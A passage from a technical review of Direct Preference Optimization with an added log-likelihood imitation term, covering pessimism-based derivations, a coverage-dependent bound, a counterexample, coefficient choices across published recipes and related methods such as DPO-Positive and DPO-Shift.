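**The normalizing constant cancels.** It drops out of this expression because the score subtracts the baseline's reward. It also drops out of L(r), which contains only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so L(r) becomes the DPO loss. The last term, β · E_q[log p₀], doesn't depend on the model in training. What remains to minimize is

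DPO loss + ηβ · E_q[−log p(y | x)]

The second part is the negative log-likelihood of the baseline policy's responses, with weight ηβ. If the baseline policy is the distribution of chosen responses, this part is the NLL term summed over tokens, with α = ηβ.

In this derivation, training the model to lower this loss is a search for the least favorable reward function, and the model itself is the policy that does best against that reward. Raising the probability of the winners takes probability from everything else, which lowers the implicit reward of untested responses relative to the winners.

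### What the bound promises

Liu and colleagues proved how good the resulting policy p̂ is. Let J be a policy's average true reward, this time without the KL penalty, and let π be any policy to compare with. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(p̂) ≤ [ 0.61 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √log(M/δ) + KL(π ‖ p₀) ] / √N

where 0.61 stands for √6/4.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of comparisons |
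| R | Upper limit on rewards, which all lie between 0 and R |
| C | Coverage coefficient, which is larger the worse the data cover the responses of π and of the baseline policy |
| M | Size of the class of reward functions, counted as the number of functions needed to approximate all of them closely |
| δ | Accepted probability that the bound fails |
| KL(π ‖ p₀) | Distance of the comparison policy from the reference model |

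The bound on the shortfall shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The factor (1 + e^R)² reflects the fact that comparisons give little information about rewards that are far apart. A response that wins 99.9% of the time and one that wins 99.99% look nearly the same in a finite sample, though their implied rewards differ by 2.3.

C is the largest ratio, over all reward functions in the class, of a function's average error on π to its root-mean-square error on the data. The error on π is measured on the reward difference between a response from π and one from the baseline. The error on the data is measured on the reward differences between paired responses. C is infinite if some reward function has zero error on the data but nonzero error on π.

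The bound holds for any π for which C is finite, even if the data do not cover every policy, so p̂ does nearly as well as the best policy that the data represent well. The true reward function is one of the candidates in the minimum, so the pessimistic score of p̂ exceeds its true value by at most the effect of noise. Because p̂ has the highest pessimistic score, its score is at least that of π. So p̂ can do much worse than π only if the score of π is far below its true value, and how far below it can be depends on how well the data cover π. Errors about the strange responses that p̂ might favor do not affect the bound.

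This also explains the choice of η. Let Δ be the root-mean-square error, on the data pairs, of the reward function that makes π look worst. This function can understate π's advantage by at most C · Δ, but its fit to the data worsens in proportion to Δ². This trade-off leaves an error proportional to C²η, and sampling noise in L(r) adds an error proportional to 1/(ηN). A larger η increases the first error and reduces the second, and they balance when η is proportional to 1/√N. The theorem also sets β to 1/√N. At the start of training, the summed NLL term pushes up the chosen response 2η times as strongly as DPO does, so in the theory this push weakens relative to DPO's as the data grow.

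The data must also cover the baseline policy. Liu and colleagues suggest using the distribution of chosen responses as the baseline because the data contain those responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) treats the coverage requirement as a limitation and develops a pessimistic version of DPO that does not need it.

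### Three responses, one of them never compared

Liu and colleagues illustrate their argument with responses a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison, which a won against b. The DPO loss is lowest whenever b has probability zero, so a policy that gives a and c half the time each minimizes it. That policy earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.675 of a reference model with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. With the imitation loss added, the only best solution is to always give a. However, gradient descent on a separate logit for each response would not lead to the policy split between a and c. It would keep raising a's logit, so the probability of a would approach 1 even without the imitation loss.

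A slightly richer dataset avoids this. Let the reference model be uniform, set β = 1, and suppose that a beat b in three of four comparisons while c was in none. With a uniform reference, the margin of a over b is m = log(p(a)/p(b)), and the average DPO loss is

−¾ · log σ(m) − ¼ · log σ(−m)

This loss is lowest when σ(m) = ¾, which means a is three times as probable as b. The loss does not depend on c, so the policies (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) fit the comparisons equally well.

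Gradient descent on separate logits reaches one of these solutions. It does not change c's logit, so training ends near (0.52, 0.17, 0.30), and c keeps most of its original probability of one third. The data provides no evidence for or against this outcome.

Suppose we add a term for imitating the winners, three of which were a and one b. The imitation loss alone is lowest at (0.75, 0.25, 0). This policy also has the 3-to-1 ratio of a to b that minimizes the DPO loss, so it is the optimum of the combined loss for any positive η. Gradient descent just takes longer to reach it when η is smaller. In terms of pessimism, the least favorable reward function fits the comparisons between a and b and makes the reward of c as low as possible. The probability of c reaches zero only because this example puts no limit on rewards. If rewards had to lie between 0 and 5, as the theory of Liu and colleagues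 would require for R = 5, c would keep a probability of about 0.5%.

### A smaller β sets the two losses against each other

The two losses agree only when β = 1. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(0.1 · m) = ¾, which makes a 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as probable as b. The imitation loss is still lowest at a ratio of 3. The combined loss is lowest at a ratio between these two, with no probability on c.

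| η | Weight of the imitation loss, ηβ | p(a) | p(b) | Ratio of a to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | about 16,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 14 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 3.4 |

The conflict arises because a small β makes the model strongly favor a response with only slightly higher reward, while imitation pushes it to match how often each response won. At η = 1, the model's implicit reward implies that a beats b 57% of the time, although a won 75% of the comparisons. Such caution may be reasonable with only four comparisons, but it would clearly fit the data poorly with thousands, which is why η shrinks in the theory as the data grow.

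The small β also reduces the need for the term. At DPO's optimum for β = 0.1, gradient descent on separate logits leaves c with a probability of only 0.4%, because a's logit has risen so far. The imitation loss can then take almost no probability from c, and it mainly raises b's probability again. In a real network, shared parameters can push up an untested response, as happened to C in the earlier example with a shared hidden vector, so the term may still help there.

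### What pessimism costs when the untested response is good

This example again uses β = 1 and assumes the true rewards of a and b are log 3 ≈ 1.10 and 0, as the comparisons suggest. The table gives the average true reward of three policies when c is bad and when c is good.

| True reward of c | Reference model | DPO alone | DPO and imitation of winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.30 | −0.03 | 0.82 |
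| 2 | 1.03 | 1.18 | 0.82 |

With pessimism, the result doesn't depend on how good c is. This protects the model well if c is bad, but if c is the best response, the model ends up worse than before training. The break-even point is a reward of 0.82 for c, the average reward of the winners. The bound still holds when c is the best response, because it gives no guarantee relative to policies that rely on responses outside the data.

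Whether this pessimism helps depends on how good the untested responses are. Most strings of tokens are nonsense, and a model loses nothing by avoiding them. But the untested responses that a reference model would plausibly write are often about as good as those in the data, and some are better.

A model may also be able to infer which untested responses are good. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers, with a reward linear in those numbers, and trained only on comparisons among the first 50. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell. This likelihood displacement was desirable. In a second simulation, with 500 responses that shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of the untested half although it had no information about them. An imitation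 term discourages both the useful extrapolation in the first simulation and the unfounded extrapolation in the second.

### A second derivation, which imitates the reference model

Fisch and colleagues reached a similar term by a different route. They start with a set of plausible reward functions and look for the policy with the best worst case over this set, measured by its advantage over the reference model:

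max over p of min over r in the set of { E_p[r] − E_p₀[r] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀) }

They exchange the maximum and minimum and put in the best policy p for each reward, again with r = β log(p/p₀) + β log Z(x). The three parts become

E_p[r] = β · KL(p ‖ p₀) + β log Z(x)

E_p₀[r] = −β · KL(p₀ ‖ p) + β log Z(x)

and the penalty −β · KL(p ‖ p₀). The normalizing constants cancel, as do the two divergences of p from p₀, and β · KL(p₀ ‖ p) is left. This is the forward KL divergence, an average over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's. The solution is therefore the policy closest to the reference model in forward KL, among all policies that are optimal for some plausible reward.

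For DPO, the plausible rewards are the implicit rewards whose loss is within some tolerance of the minimum. Minimizing forward KL under that constraint leads, by a standard Lagrange-multiplier argument, to a penalized loss:

DPO loss + γ · KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The constant γ replaces the tolerance, and a larger γ corresponds to a wider set of plausible rewards. Since KL(p₀ ‖ p) equals E_p₀[−log p] plus a constant, the penalty is a negative log-likelihood on responses sampled from the reference model. This gives Liu and colleagues' objective with the reference model as baseline and γ = ηβ.

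So both derivations justify an imitation loss, but this one imitates the reference model's typical responses, good and bad, while the recipes of Meta and of Pang and colleagues imitate winners. In the three-response example, with the reference model as baseline, c keeps a probability of exactly one third for any positive γ, because neither DPO nor the penalty pushes it away from that value. For a small γ the optimum is about (0.50, 0.17, 0.33). The average reward is then 0.18 above the reference model's whether c is good or bad. Imitating winners gives a much higher average reward than this if c is bad, but a lower one than the reference model's if c is good.

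The difference comes from what counts as a risk in each version. If the baseline contains c, abandoning c is also risky because c may be good, whereas only producing c is risky if the baseline consists of winners. Pessimism therefore implies that a model should avoid untested responses only if the baseline never gives them.

Fisch and colleagues tested their version, called pessimistic DPO, on TL;DR. They used 30,000 training pairs and varied the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. They then scored the trained models with a separate reward model that tended to favor longer summaries. Pessimistic DPO showed no benefit over methods that trained the policy to match an explicit reward model. Those methods beat plain DPO when the data favored short summaries, and the best of them used several reward models with different biases about length. In this experiment, better information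 about the reward helped more than the added imitation loss.

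## Whether the pessimism guarantee covers language models as they are trained

Liu and colleagues proved their bound for the policy with the highest pessimistic score, which nobody can compute for a language model. They train with a loss that developers can minimize, DPO plus the imitation term, which comes from exchanging the maximum over policies with the minimum over reward functions. The bound applies to a trained model only if that exchange does not change the solution, and it also assumes particular coefficients and a well-covered baseline policy.

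### When the exchange is allowed

The exchange requires a condition that Liu and colleagues call "convex-like". For any two reward functions in the class and any weighted average of the scores they give to policies, the class must contain a function that gives every policy a score no higher than that average. A class meets this condition if it contains every weighted average of its members, as do the class of linear functions of fixed features and the class of all functions whose steepness stays below some limit. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a closely related method, value-incentivized preference optimization, which also penalizes the best value achievable under a reward function. Its shortfall also shrinks as 1/√N for linear functions.

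The functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent do not usually form a convex class. In DPO, averaging two implicit rewards means taking the geometric mean of two models' probabilities for every whole response and rescaling the results to sum to one. Another network of the same size usually can't represent the resulting distribution exactly.

### A counterexample with four responses

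Huang and colleagues constructed a case in which the exchange fails. It has two equally likely prompts, four responses and two candidate reward functions, r₁ and r₂. The true reward function is r₁. The two functions agree on the first prompt. The table shows the second prompt, with n as the number of comparisons in the dataset.

| Response | Probability under the reference model | Reward under r₁ (true) | Reward under r₂ |
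|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| D | the rest | 0 | 0 |

B and C are so rare that the dataset may contain neither. Huang and colleagues show that the probability of this is at least 6%, and about 14% for large n. The two functions then fit the comparisons equally well. The best policy also earns the same under both, so the pessimistic penalty does not separate them. If training settles on r₂, the model will favor C, which is worthless, when always answering A would have earned 0.5. The reference model answers A half the time, so the data cover this safe policy well, and under the guarantee, the learned policy should match it.

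The size of the failure depends on β. Under r₂, the model prefers C to A when β is below 1/(2 log n), which is 0.045 for 60,000 comparisons. Huang and colleagues prove that below this threshold the shortfall, averaged over both prompts, is at least 1/16 however large n becomes. The theorem of Liu and colleagues sets β to 0.004 for that many comparisons, far below the threshold.

Above the threshold, the proven shortfall is only about 0.04/log n. It is the usual effect of a KL penalty, which keeps the model from always giving the best response. Picking the wrong reward function doesn't cause it, because it arises at the first prompt, where the two reward functions agree. A developer could therefore avoid the worst failure by keeping β high, but the shortfall from the penalty would then shrink only very slowly as data accumulate.

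The example also shows why convexity helps. Suppose the class also contained the average of r₁ and r₂, which gives A, B and C a reward of 0.5 each. It fits the data as well as the other two, but the best policy gets only about 0.5 under it, compared with nearly 1 under r₁ or r₂ when β is small. The pessimistic objective would therefore select the average. The corresponding model almost always answers A, because the reference model gives A much more often than B or C, so the failure no longer occurs.

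### What the counterexample means for real training

Huang and colleagues used the reference model as the baseline policy in their counterexample, whereas most recipes imitate the chosen responses. The tie remains with that baseline, because the data contain neither B nor C, and the models for r₁ and r₂ give identical probabilities to A and D. The counterexample also doesn't need a tie. If r₂ gave C a reward of 0.99 instead of 1, the best policy would earn slightly less under r₂, and the pessimistic objective would strictly prefer the wrong function.

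The counterexample is otherwise far from practice. Its class contains only two reward functions and not their average, while a network with billions of parameters can represent a huge number of functions, perhaps including some close to that average. The counterexample also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Real training starts at the reference model and takes small steps, usually for an epoch or two. To reproduce the failure, those steps would have to make a response tens of thousands of times more likely even though no comparison contains it. Shared parameters make that possible, but the counterexample does not show that it is common.

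It is also unclear whether the β of a real recipe lies below the threshold, because the threshold scales with the range of rewards. At β = 0.1 with 60,000 comparisons, a model in the example would answer A about 99% of the time. If rewards ranged from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the same β would be equivalent to 0.02 in the original example, and the model would answer C.

Huang and colleagues conclude that DPO with the added term is "insufficient to mitigate overoptimization", but their counterexample supports only the claim that no guarantee of this kind holds for arbitrary classes of models. The term may still reduce overoptimization in a particular language model. Huang and colleagues accept Liu and colleagues' bound for the original max-min objective, which needs no convexity. Their objection means that this bound can't be assumed to apply to the loss that developers use.

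In their December 2024 revision, Liu and colleagues explicitly state the convex-like condition as an assumption but do not discuss the counterexample. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) extends their bound to comparisons collected in sequence, with the reference model as baseline. This relaxes the assumption that all data come from one fixed distribution, which does not hold for recipes with several rounds of data collection.

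*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* treats both Liu and colleagues' result and Huang and colleagues' as the right type of guarantee, one that depends only on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match. But it criticizes both methods for needing to know the coverage coefficient C in advance to reach comparable rates. In Liu and colleagues' proof, for example, the best η is proportional to 1/C, and nobody knows C for a real preference dataset. With that η, the factor C² + 1 in the bound becomes 2C, which for C = 10 means 20 instead of 101.

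Pessimism is harder to implement here than optimism. Huang and colleagues point out that an optimistic version of the objective, which reverses the sign of the imitation term, has guarantees without convexity when training can collect new feedback. They find this surprising. One possible reason convexity isn't needed is that optimism maximizes over both reward functions and policies, and the order of two maximizations doesn't matter.

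### Coefficients that should shrink with the data

In the theorem, both coefficients depend on the number of comparisons N:

η = √(24 · log(M/δ) / N) / (1 + e^R)², β = 1/√N

As before, R is the upper limit on rewards, M the size of the reward class and δ the accepted probability of failure. The weight on the summed log-likelihood is ηβ, which shrinks as 1/N, so it should be a hundred times smaller with a hundred times more data. DPO's gradient also shrinks with β, so the term should become only ten times weaker relative to DPO.

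The published recipes use fixed coefficients. To compare them with the theorem, one can convert each to a weight on the summed log-likelihood and then divide by β to get η. At the start of training, the log-likelihood term's gradient on the chosen response is 2η times DPO's.

| Recipe | β | Coefficient as published | Weight on the summed log-likelihood | Equivalent η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first chat model | 0.01 | η = 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
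| Liu and colleagues, second chat model | 0.05 | η = 0.005 | 0.00025 | 0.005 |
| Liu and colleagues, mathematics and code | 0.5 | 0.2, averaged over 200 tokens | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3, if averaged over 284 tokens | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0007 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3, if summed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Iterative RPO | 0.1 | 1, averaged over 200 tokens | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Refusal experiment, Llama and Gemma, if summed | 0.1 | 0.1 and 1 | 0.1 and 1 | 1 and 10 |

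The 200-token lengths are illustrative. 284 tokens is the mean response length in Meta's preference data, but Meta does not say whether it averaged the loss over tokens. If it did, η also differed between data types. Coding responses averaged 463 tokens, which gives an η of about 0.004, and responses about reasoning and tools averaged 130 tokens, which gives an η of about 0.015. The theorem gives no reason to trust short answers more than long ones.

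The values for Liu and colleagues' chat models are also uncertain. The main text gives η as 0.005, chosen by performance on held-out data, but one appendix table lists 0.01 and 0.05 under "eta", and another lists 0.5 for the mathematics and code runs. These are probably values of β, which has no row in either table even though the main text refers readers to the appendix for the training settings. The 0.005 may also be the coefficient of the loss itself rather than η, in which case η would be 0.5 for the first chat model and 0.1 for the second.

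There is some reason to suspect this. With an η of 0.005, the term's initial push is 1% as strong as DPO's. A push that small can stop the likelihood of a chosen response from falling only when DPO's upward and downward pushes on it almost cancel. Yet Liu and colleagues report that the likelihood of chosen responses stayed notably higher with the term than without it.

The theory predicts neither Liu and colleagues' coefficient of 0.005 nor the similar 0.007 for Llama 3. For 60,000 comparisons and rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives η = 0.005 if log(M/δ) is about 12, which corresponds to a class of only a few thousand reward functions. Raising the reward limit to 5 lowers η to about 0.000003. Keeping the limit at 1 but counting every setting of a 7-billion-parameter network at 16 bits per parameter raises η to about 400. Almost any coefficient is therefore consistent with the formula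 under some assumptions about the reward limit R and the class size M.

The same problem affects the bound itself. With 60,000 comparisons, rewards between 0 and 1, and C = 1, the bound is smaller than the whole range of rewards only if log(M/δ) is below about 210, even without the KL term. Specifying one member of a class that size takes about 300 bits. If rewards range from 0 to 5, the bound exceeds the range for every class because of the factor (1 + e^R)². *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* cites a conjecture that an exponential dependence on the reward range is unavoidable when learning from a fixed dataset. The method may still work well, since bounds of this kind are often very loose and counting parameters is a crude measure of a network's flexibility, but the theorem can't be used to set the coefficient for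 a real model.

Fixing the coefficients also changes what the bound promises as data accumulate. For arbitrary η and β, and with κ = 1/(1 + e^R)², Liu and colleagues' proof limits the shortfall to

C²η / (8κ²) + 3 · log(M/δ) / (ηN) + β · KL(π ‖ p₀)

Only the middle part of the bound shrinks as N grows. At β = 0.1, a good policy whose KL divergence from the reference model is 20 adds 2 to the bound, twice the reward range if rewards lie between 0 and 1. So the theorem does not guarantee that a fixed recipe approaches the best covered policy with more data.

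Liu and colleagues' experiments do not follow the theorem's scaling either. They used η = 0.005 for both chat models, although they trained the first on about 60,000 prompts and the second on about 7,000. Other things being equal, the formula would make η about three times as large for the smaller dataset. They did not publish results for other values of η, so it is unknown how much the choice mattered.

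### Whether the data cover the chosen responses

The coverage coefficient C concerns errors in a policy's estimated advantage over the baseline. The baseline has no advantage over itself under any reward function, so C is zero when the baseline is also the comparison policy. The guarantee for the max-min objective therefore implies, without any coverage assumption, that the resulting policy does about as well as the baseline, up to sampling noise and a penalty that grows with the KL divergence of the baseline from the reference model.

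When the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, the guarantee is that the trained model will do about as well as one that imitates those responses perfectly, so its value depends on how good they are. In Iterative RPO, the chosen responses are correct solutions, so this is a high standard. In the delta learning experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses for an 8-billion-parameter one, so the guarantee is very weak.

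The guarantee promises more than imitation only if the data cover a policy better than the baseline. Liu and colleagues argue that it is enough for the chosen responses to cover that policy. They reason that preference labels are random, so either response in a pair could have won, and winning responses appear on both sides of the comparisons. This holds when both responses come independently from the same model. A response's share among the winners is then at most twice its share among all responses, because it can win at most every comparison it appears in.

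The argument is weaker when the two responses in a pair come from different sources. If the winner always comes from a stronger model, the comparisons never rank two strong answers against each other, and a reward function that only identifies which model wrote each answer would fit them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument needs the two responses to be of similar quality, which they expect in practice. But Meta trained Llama 3 on pairs from different models and discarded those in which annotators found one response only slightly better, which removed many of the close comparisons the argument relies on.

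Iterative RPO also departs from the theorem's assumptions. A correct solution always wins against an incorrect one in its data, but the theorem requires rewards between 0 and R, which limit the win rate to σ(R), or 99.3% for R = 5. No reward function within those bounds can reproduce the labels exactly, so the theorem's assumption that its class contains the true reward function fails.

*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) gives an example in which poor coverage hurts a good response. Only the third of three responses earns any reward. The reference model gives it 58% of the time, but it appears in only one of the N comparisons, which it lost. DPO lowers its probability because it lost, and the imitation term lowers it because it is nearly absent from the data. For any η, the best model in the allowed range under the combined objective gives each response a third of the time, so the average reward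 falls from 0.58 to 0.33.

This does not contradict the bound, because the data hardly cover the third response, and the trained model still does better than the winners it imitates. But the model ends up worse than it started. If the baseline were the reference model, the guarantee of doing about as well as the baseline would have ruled out such a large decline, given enough data. The standard choice is to imitate the winners, which does not provide this protection.

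The training data must also cover the prompts. Liu and colleagues prove that the bound holds on new prompts if it is multiplied by the largest ratio of a prompt's probability in the new distribution to its probability in training. To support this condition for their chat benchmarks, they used an OpenAI embedding model to turn prompts into vectors of 1,536 numbers, then plotted the two directions of greatest variation. The benchmark and training prompts overlapped in these plots. This suggests that their broad topics are similar, but two dimensions can't establish a limit on the ratio for individual prompts.

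### The experiments of Liu and colleagues

The theorem's recommendation could still be good where the theorem does not apply. Liu and colleagues tested it by repeating the training of two released chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma, with and without the log-likelihood term. Zephyr-7b-beta starts from a fine-tuned Mistral model and trains for one epoch on UltraFeedback. Zephyr-7b-gemma starts from a fine-tuned Gemma model and trains for two epochs on a smaller mixture of public preference data. The other settings were the same with and without the term, and both models used the chosen responses as the baseline.

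For the first comparison, GPT-4 judged answers to 200 held-out prompts and gave usable judgments on 150. The model trained with the term beat plain DPO 56% of the time in the Mistral series and 54% in the Gemma series. With 150 prompts, the standard error is about 4 points, so these results are about 1.5 and 1 standard errors from an even split. The pooled win rate is 55%, about 1.7 standard errors from an even split, which is suggestive but could be chance.

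The table gives the benchmark results, including AlpacaEval 2 win rates with and without a correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | DPO + NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral series | MT-Bench (out of 10) | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 4.7% | 17.3% | 21.0% |
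| Gemma series | MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 4.6% | 13.7% | 13.9% |

The log-likelihood term never lowered a score, but most of its gains were small compared with DPO's own. In the Mistral series, DPO raised the MT-Bench score by 2.19 points and the term added another 0.10. The main exception is MT-Bench in the Gemma series, where the term's gain of 0.23 was about half as large as DPO's. Direct comparisons between the two versions show a similar pattern. The Mistral model with the term beat plain DPO 57.8% of the time on MT-Bench, about two standard errors above 50%. The Gemma model with the term won 52.0% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, or 51.3% after the length correction.

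Differences between training runs may matter more than the log-likelihood term. Liu and colleagues followed the setup of Zephyr-7b-beta, which was also trained with DPO. The released Zephyr model scored 13.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, while Liu and colleagues' own DPO run scored 21.2%. This 8-point gap is almost four times the gain from adding the term. They list a single random seed, 42, in their appendix, so there is no estimate of how much the scores would vary between runs.

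The clearest gains were in mathematics and reasoning. For these tests, Liu and colleagues retrained the Gemma model with different software and the averaged form of the term. They tested it without worked examples or step-by-step prompting.

| Test | Before preference training | DPO | DPO + NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.4% | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| ARC-Easy | 75.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 45.8% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
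| MBPP (short Python programs) | 50.3% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| MBPP, plus version | 44.2% | 43.9% | 46.3% |

The gains of 4.6 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on ARC-Easy are each more than two standard errors, judging by the size of the test sets. The log-likelihood term made almost no difference on ARC-Challenge and the ordinary version of MBPP. On GSM8K, plain DPO left accuracy unchanged, and the gain appeared only when the term was added. Similarly, imitation alone produced nearly all of the gain on MATH in Iterative RPO.

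These experiments are better evidence that the term helps a little than that pessimism is the reason. Liu and colleagues did not train a model by imitation alone on the same chosen responses, so the results don't separate the effect of imitating good answers from that of avoiding untested ones. They also did not measure how much probability the models gave to responses unlike those in the data, or whether such responses were worse.

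They measured the log-probability of the chosen responses and read its steady fall under plain DPO as a sign of overoptimization. But it also falls when probability shifts harmlessly to other responses, so the fall alone doesn't show that the mechanism in the theory is at work.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that SimPO does well without a pessimistic term or a reference model. It concludes that reference models are neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent overoptimization on a fixed dataset, and that stability depends on how the learning rate, the margin and the model's capacity interact. It also reports a failed attempt to reproduce the results of Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method, which replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence. If ordinary training settings can prevent much of the damage, a modest gain from the log-likelihood term at one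 learning rate may come partly from compensating for settings that did not suit plain DPO.

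## Where the two explanations predict different results

In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the log-likelihood term kept the chosen responses more likely and made the answers somewhat better. We would expect these results whether the term works by stopping the fall in likelihood or by making training pessimistic. To tell the explanations apart, we need situations where they predict different results, or methods that provide one of the supposed benefits without the other.

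### How the explanations can both hold

Liu and colleagues treat the falling likelihood as a symptom of overoptimization, in which the chosen responses lose the probability that overrated responses gain.

Huang and colleagues work out a case where this happens, using four responses like those in their counterexample. Suppose the reference model gives A 50% of the time, B and C 5% each, and D 40%, and the data contain only A and D. Training settles on a reward function that wrongly gives C a reward of 1 and A only 0.5. With β = 0.1, the DPO model then gives C 94% of the time, and the probability of A falls from 50% to 6%, even though A tends to win its comparisons. D becomes less likely too. A's probability falls because of the mistaken reward for C, which nobody compared with any other response.

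The one-token experiments of Razin and colleagues are harder to explain by noisy preference data, because each used one prompt and one preference pair, such as No over Never. The tokens' output weights determined where the probability moved, and repeating the same comparison would not have changed that.

The two cases are still related, because in both the DPO loss doesn't determine what happens to a third response. In the four-response example, that depends on the small set of reward functions that training can choose from, and in a network, on the parameters that responses share. Huang and colleagues attribute the fall in their example to function approximation, which is close to what Razin and colleagues describe geometrically.

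The two explanations suggest different remedies. A large enough sample from the same source would include C and correct its reward. More comparisons between No and Never would not stop probability from moving to Yes, but a comparison that included Yes might, and so might a stronger upward push on No.

### Four situations that separate them

The table lists the effects we would expect from the NLL term if each explanation alone accounted for the term's benefit. These predictions are rough because none of the explanations implies a specific size for the benefit.

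| Situation | Term stops the fall in likelihood | Term adds pessimism | Term adds imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset grows, with the same kind of pairs | Still needed, since extra pairs can also interfere with each other | Less needed, and the best weight relative to DPO's shrinks | As useful as before, if the chosen answers are better than the model's own |
| The term imitates samples from the reference model instead of the winners | Helps if the chosen responses resemble those samples | Still protects against untested responses, but with a lower standard to match | Little or no gain, since the model already gives such answers |
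| The model in training writes the pairs | Still helps, since such pairs can conflict strongly | Helps less, since the data cover more of what the model would write | Helps only if selection makes the chosen answers better than the model's average |
| The chosen likelihood was not falling | No benefit | Can still help, if bad untested responses are gaining probability | Full benefit |

The published experiments cover the last situation, because the log-likelihood term improved accuracy on MATH and ARC-Challenge even though the average likelihood of chosen responses was not falling. Of the three accounts, imitation fits the MATH result best.

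In the first round of Iterative RPO on GSM8K, the model had written nearly all of the responses in its training pairs, and the log-likelihood term still raised accuracy by 11 points. This is only weak evidence against pessimism, because thirty samples per problem are few and the trained model may write solutions that the starting model would not.

Testing the effect of dataset size would take little compute. One could train on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 pairs from the same source, search for the best coefficient at each size, and check whether it shrinks as the dataset grows, as the theorem of Liu and colleagues predicts. Comparing published recipes would not isolate this effect, because they also differ in models, tasks and normalization.

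Imitating the reference model is the cleanest way to remove imitation of good answers while keeping a form of pessimism. Fisch and colleagues derived this version of the objective and found no advantage over fitting an explicit reward model.

### Replacing the term

Several methods change the DPO loss instead of adding a term to it. Let u be the log-probability ratio of the chosen response, log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)), and v that of the rejected response. The DPO loss is −log σ(β(u − v)), where u − v is the margin. Each method replaces the margin with another quantity, which changes how strongly training affects the probability of each response.

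| Method | Quantity in place of the margin | Upward push on the chosen response | Downward push on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | u − v | 1 | 1 |
| DPO-Positive | u − v − λ · max(0, −u) | 1 + λ if u < 0, otherwise 1 | 1 |
| DPO-Shift | u − f · v | 1 | f |
| SquaredPO | u · e⁻ᵘ − v · e⁻ᵛ | (1 − u) · e⁻ᵘ | (1 − v) · e⁻ᵛ |
| χ²-preference optimization | (eᵘ + u) − (eᵛ + v) | 1 + eᵘ | 1 + eᵛ |

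The last two columns leave out the common weight w, which still shrinks as the loss falls, unlike the push from the NLL term.

### DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift

DPO-Positive (Pal et al., 2024) comes closest to stopping the fall in the chosen response's likelihood without doing anything else. Its penalty is zero while the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. Below that level, the penalty makes the upward push on the response 1 + λ times as strong. With λ = 5, a step on a single pair can then lower the chosen response's likelihood only if the conflict ratio g⁺·g⁻ / |g⁺|² is above 6.

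Pal and colleagues report that DPO-Positive beat plain DPO on a range of datasets, including some where the two responses in a pair differ a lot. This shows that penalizing a fall in the chosen response's likelihood can help, but the more relevant test here would compare DPO-Positive with DPO plus the NLL term on the same pairs. MATH would be a good dataset for that test. Where few chosen responses lose probability, DPO-Positive is nearly the same as plain DPO, so any large advantage of the NLL term would have to come from something other than preventing that loss.

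DPO-Shift multiplies the downward push on the rejected response by a factor f below 1. Yang and colleagues show that if the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods, g⁺ and g⁻, point in similar directions, one training step leaves the chosen response more likely than a DPO step would. The difference is proportional to (1 − f) · g⁺·g⁻. The margin between the two responses is usually smaller than with DPO.

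A little algebra shows what the method adds:

u − f · v = f · (u − v) + (1 − f) · u

DPO-Shift is DPO on a slightly reduced margin plus a small reward for making the chosen response more likely. This reward is a form of imitation, and unlike the penalty in DPO-Positive, it still applies when the chosen response is already more likely than under the reference model. With the settings of Pang and colleagues and a 200-token response, DPO plus the NLL term starts by pushing the rejected response down about 0.91 times as strongly as it pushes the chosen one up, much like DPO-Shift with f = 0.91. At a margin of 50, this ratio has dropped to about 0.12 with the NLL term, while DPO-Shift keeps it constant.

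The formula also explains why Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text when Yang and colleagues set f to 1.05. With f above 1, the loss improves when both responses become less likely by the same amount. In plain DPO, where f = 1, the same change leaves the loss unchanged.

In their main experiments, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on UltraFeedback for one epoch, after supervised fine-tuning. They used GPT-4o to score the answers on MT-Bench. The table gives some of the scores for constant values of f.

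| f | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
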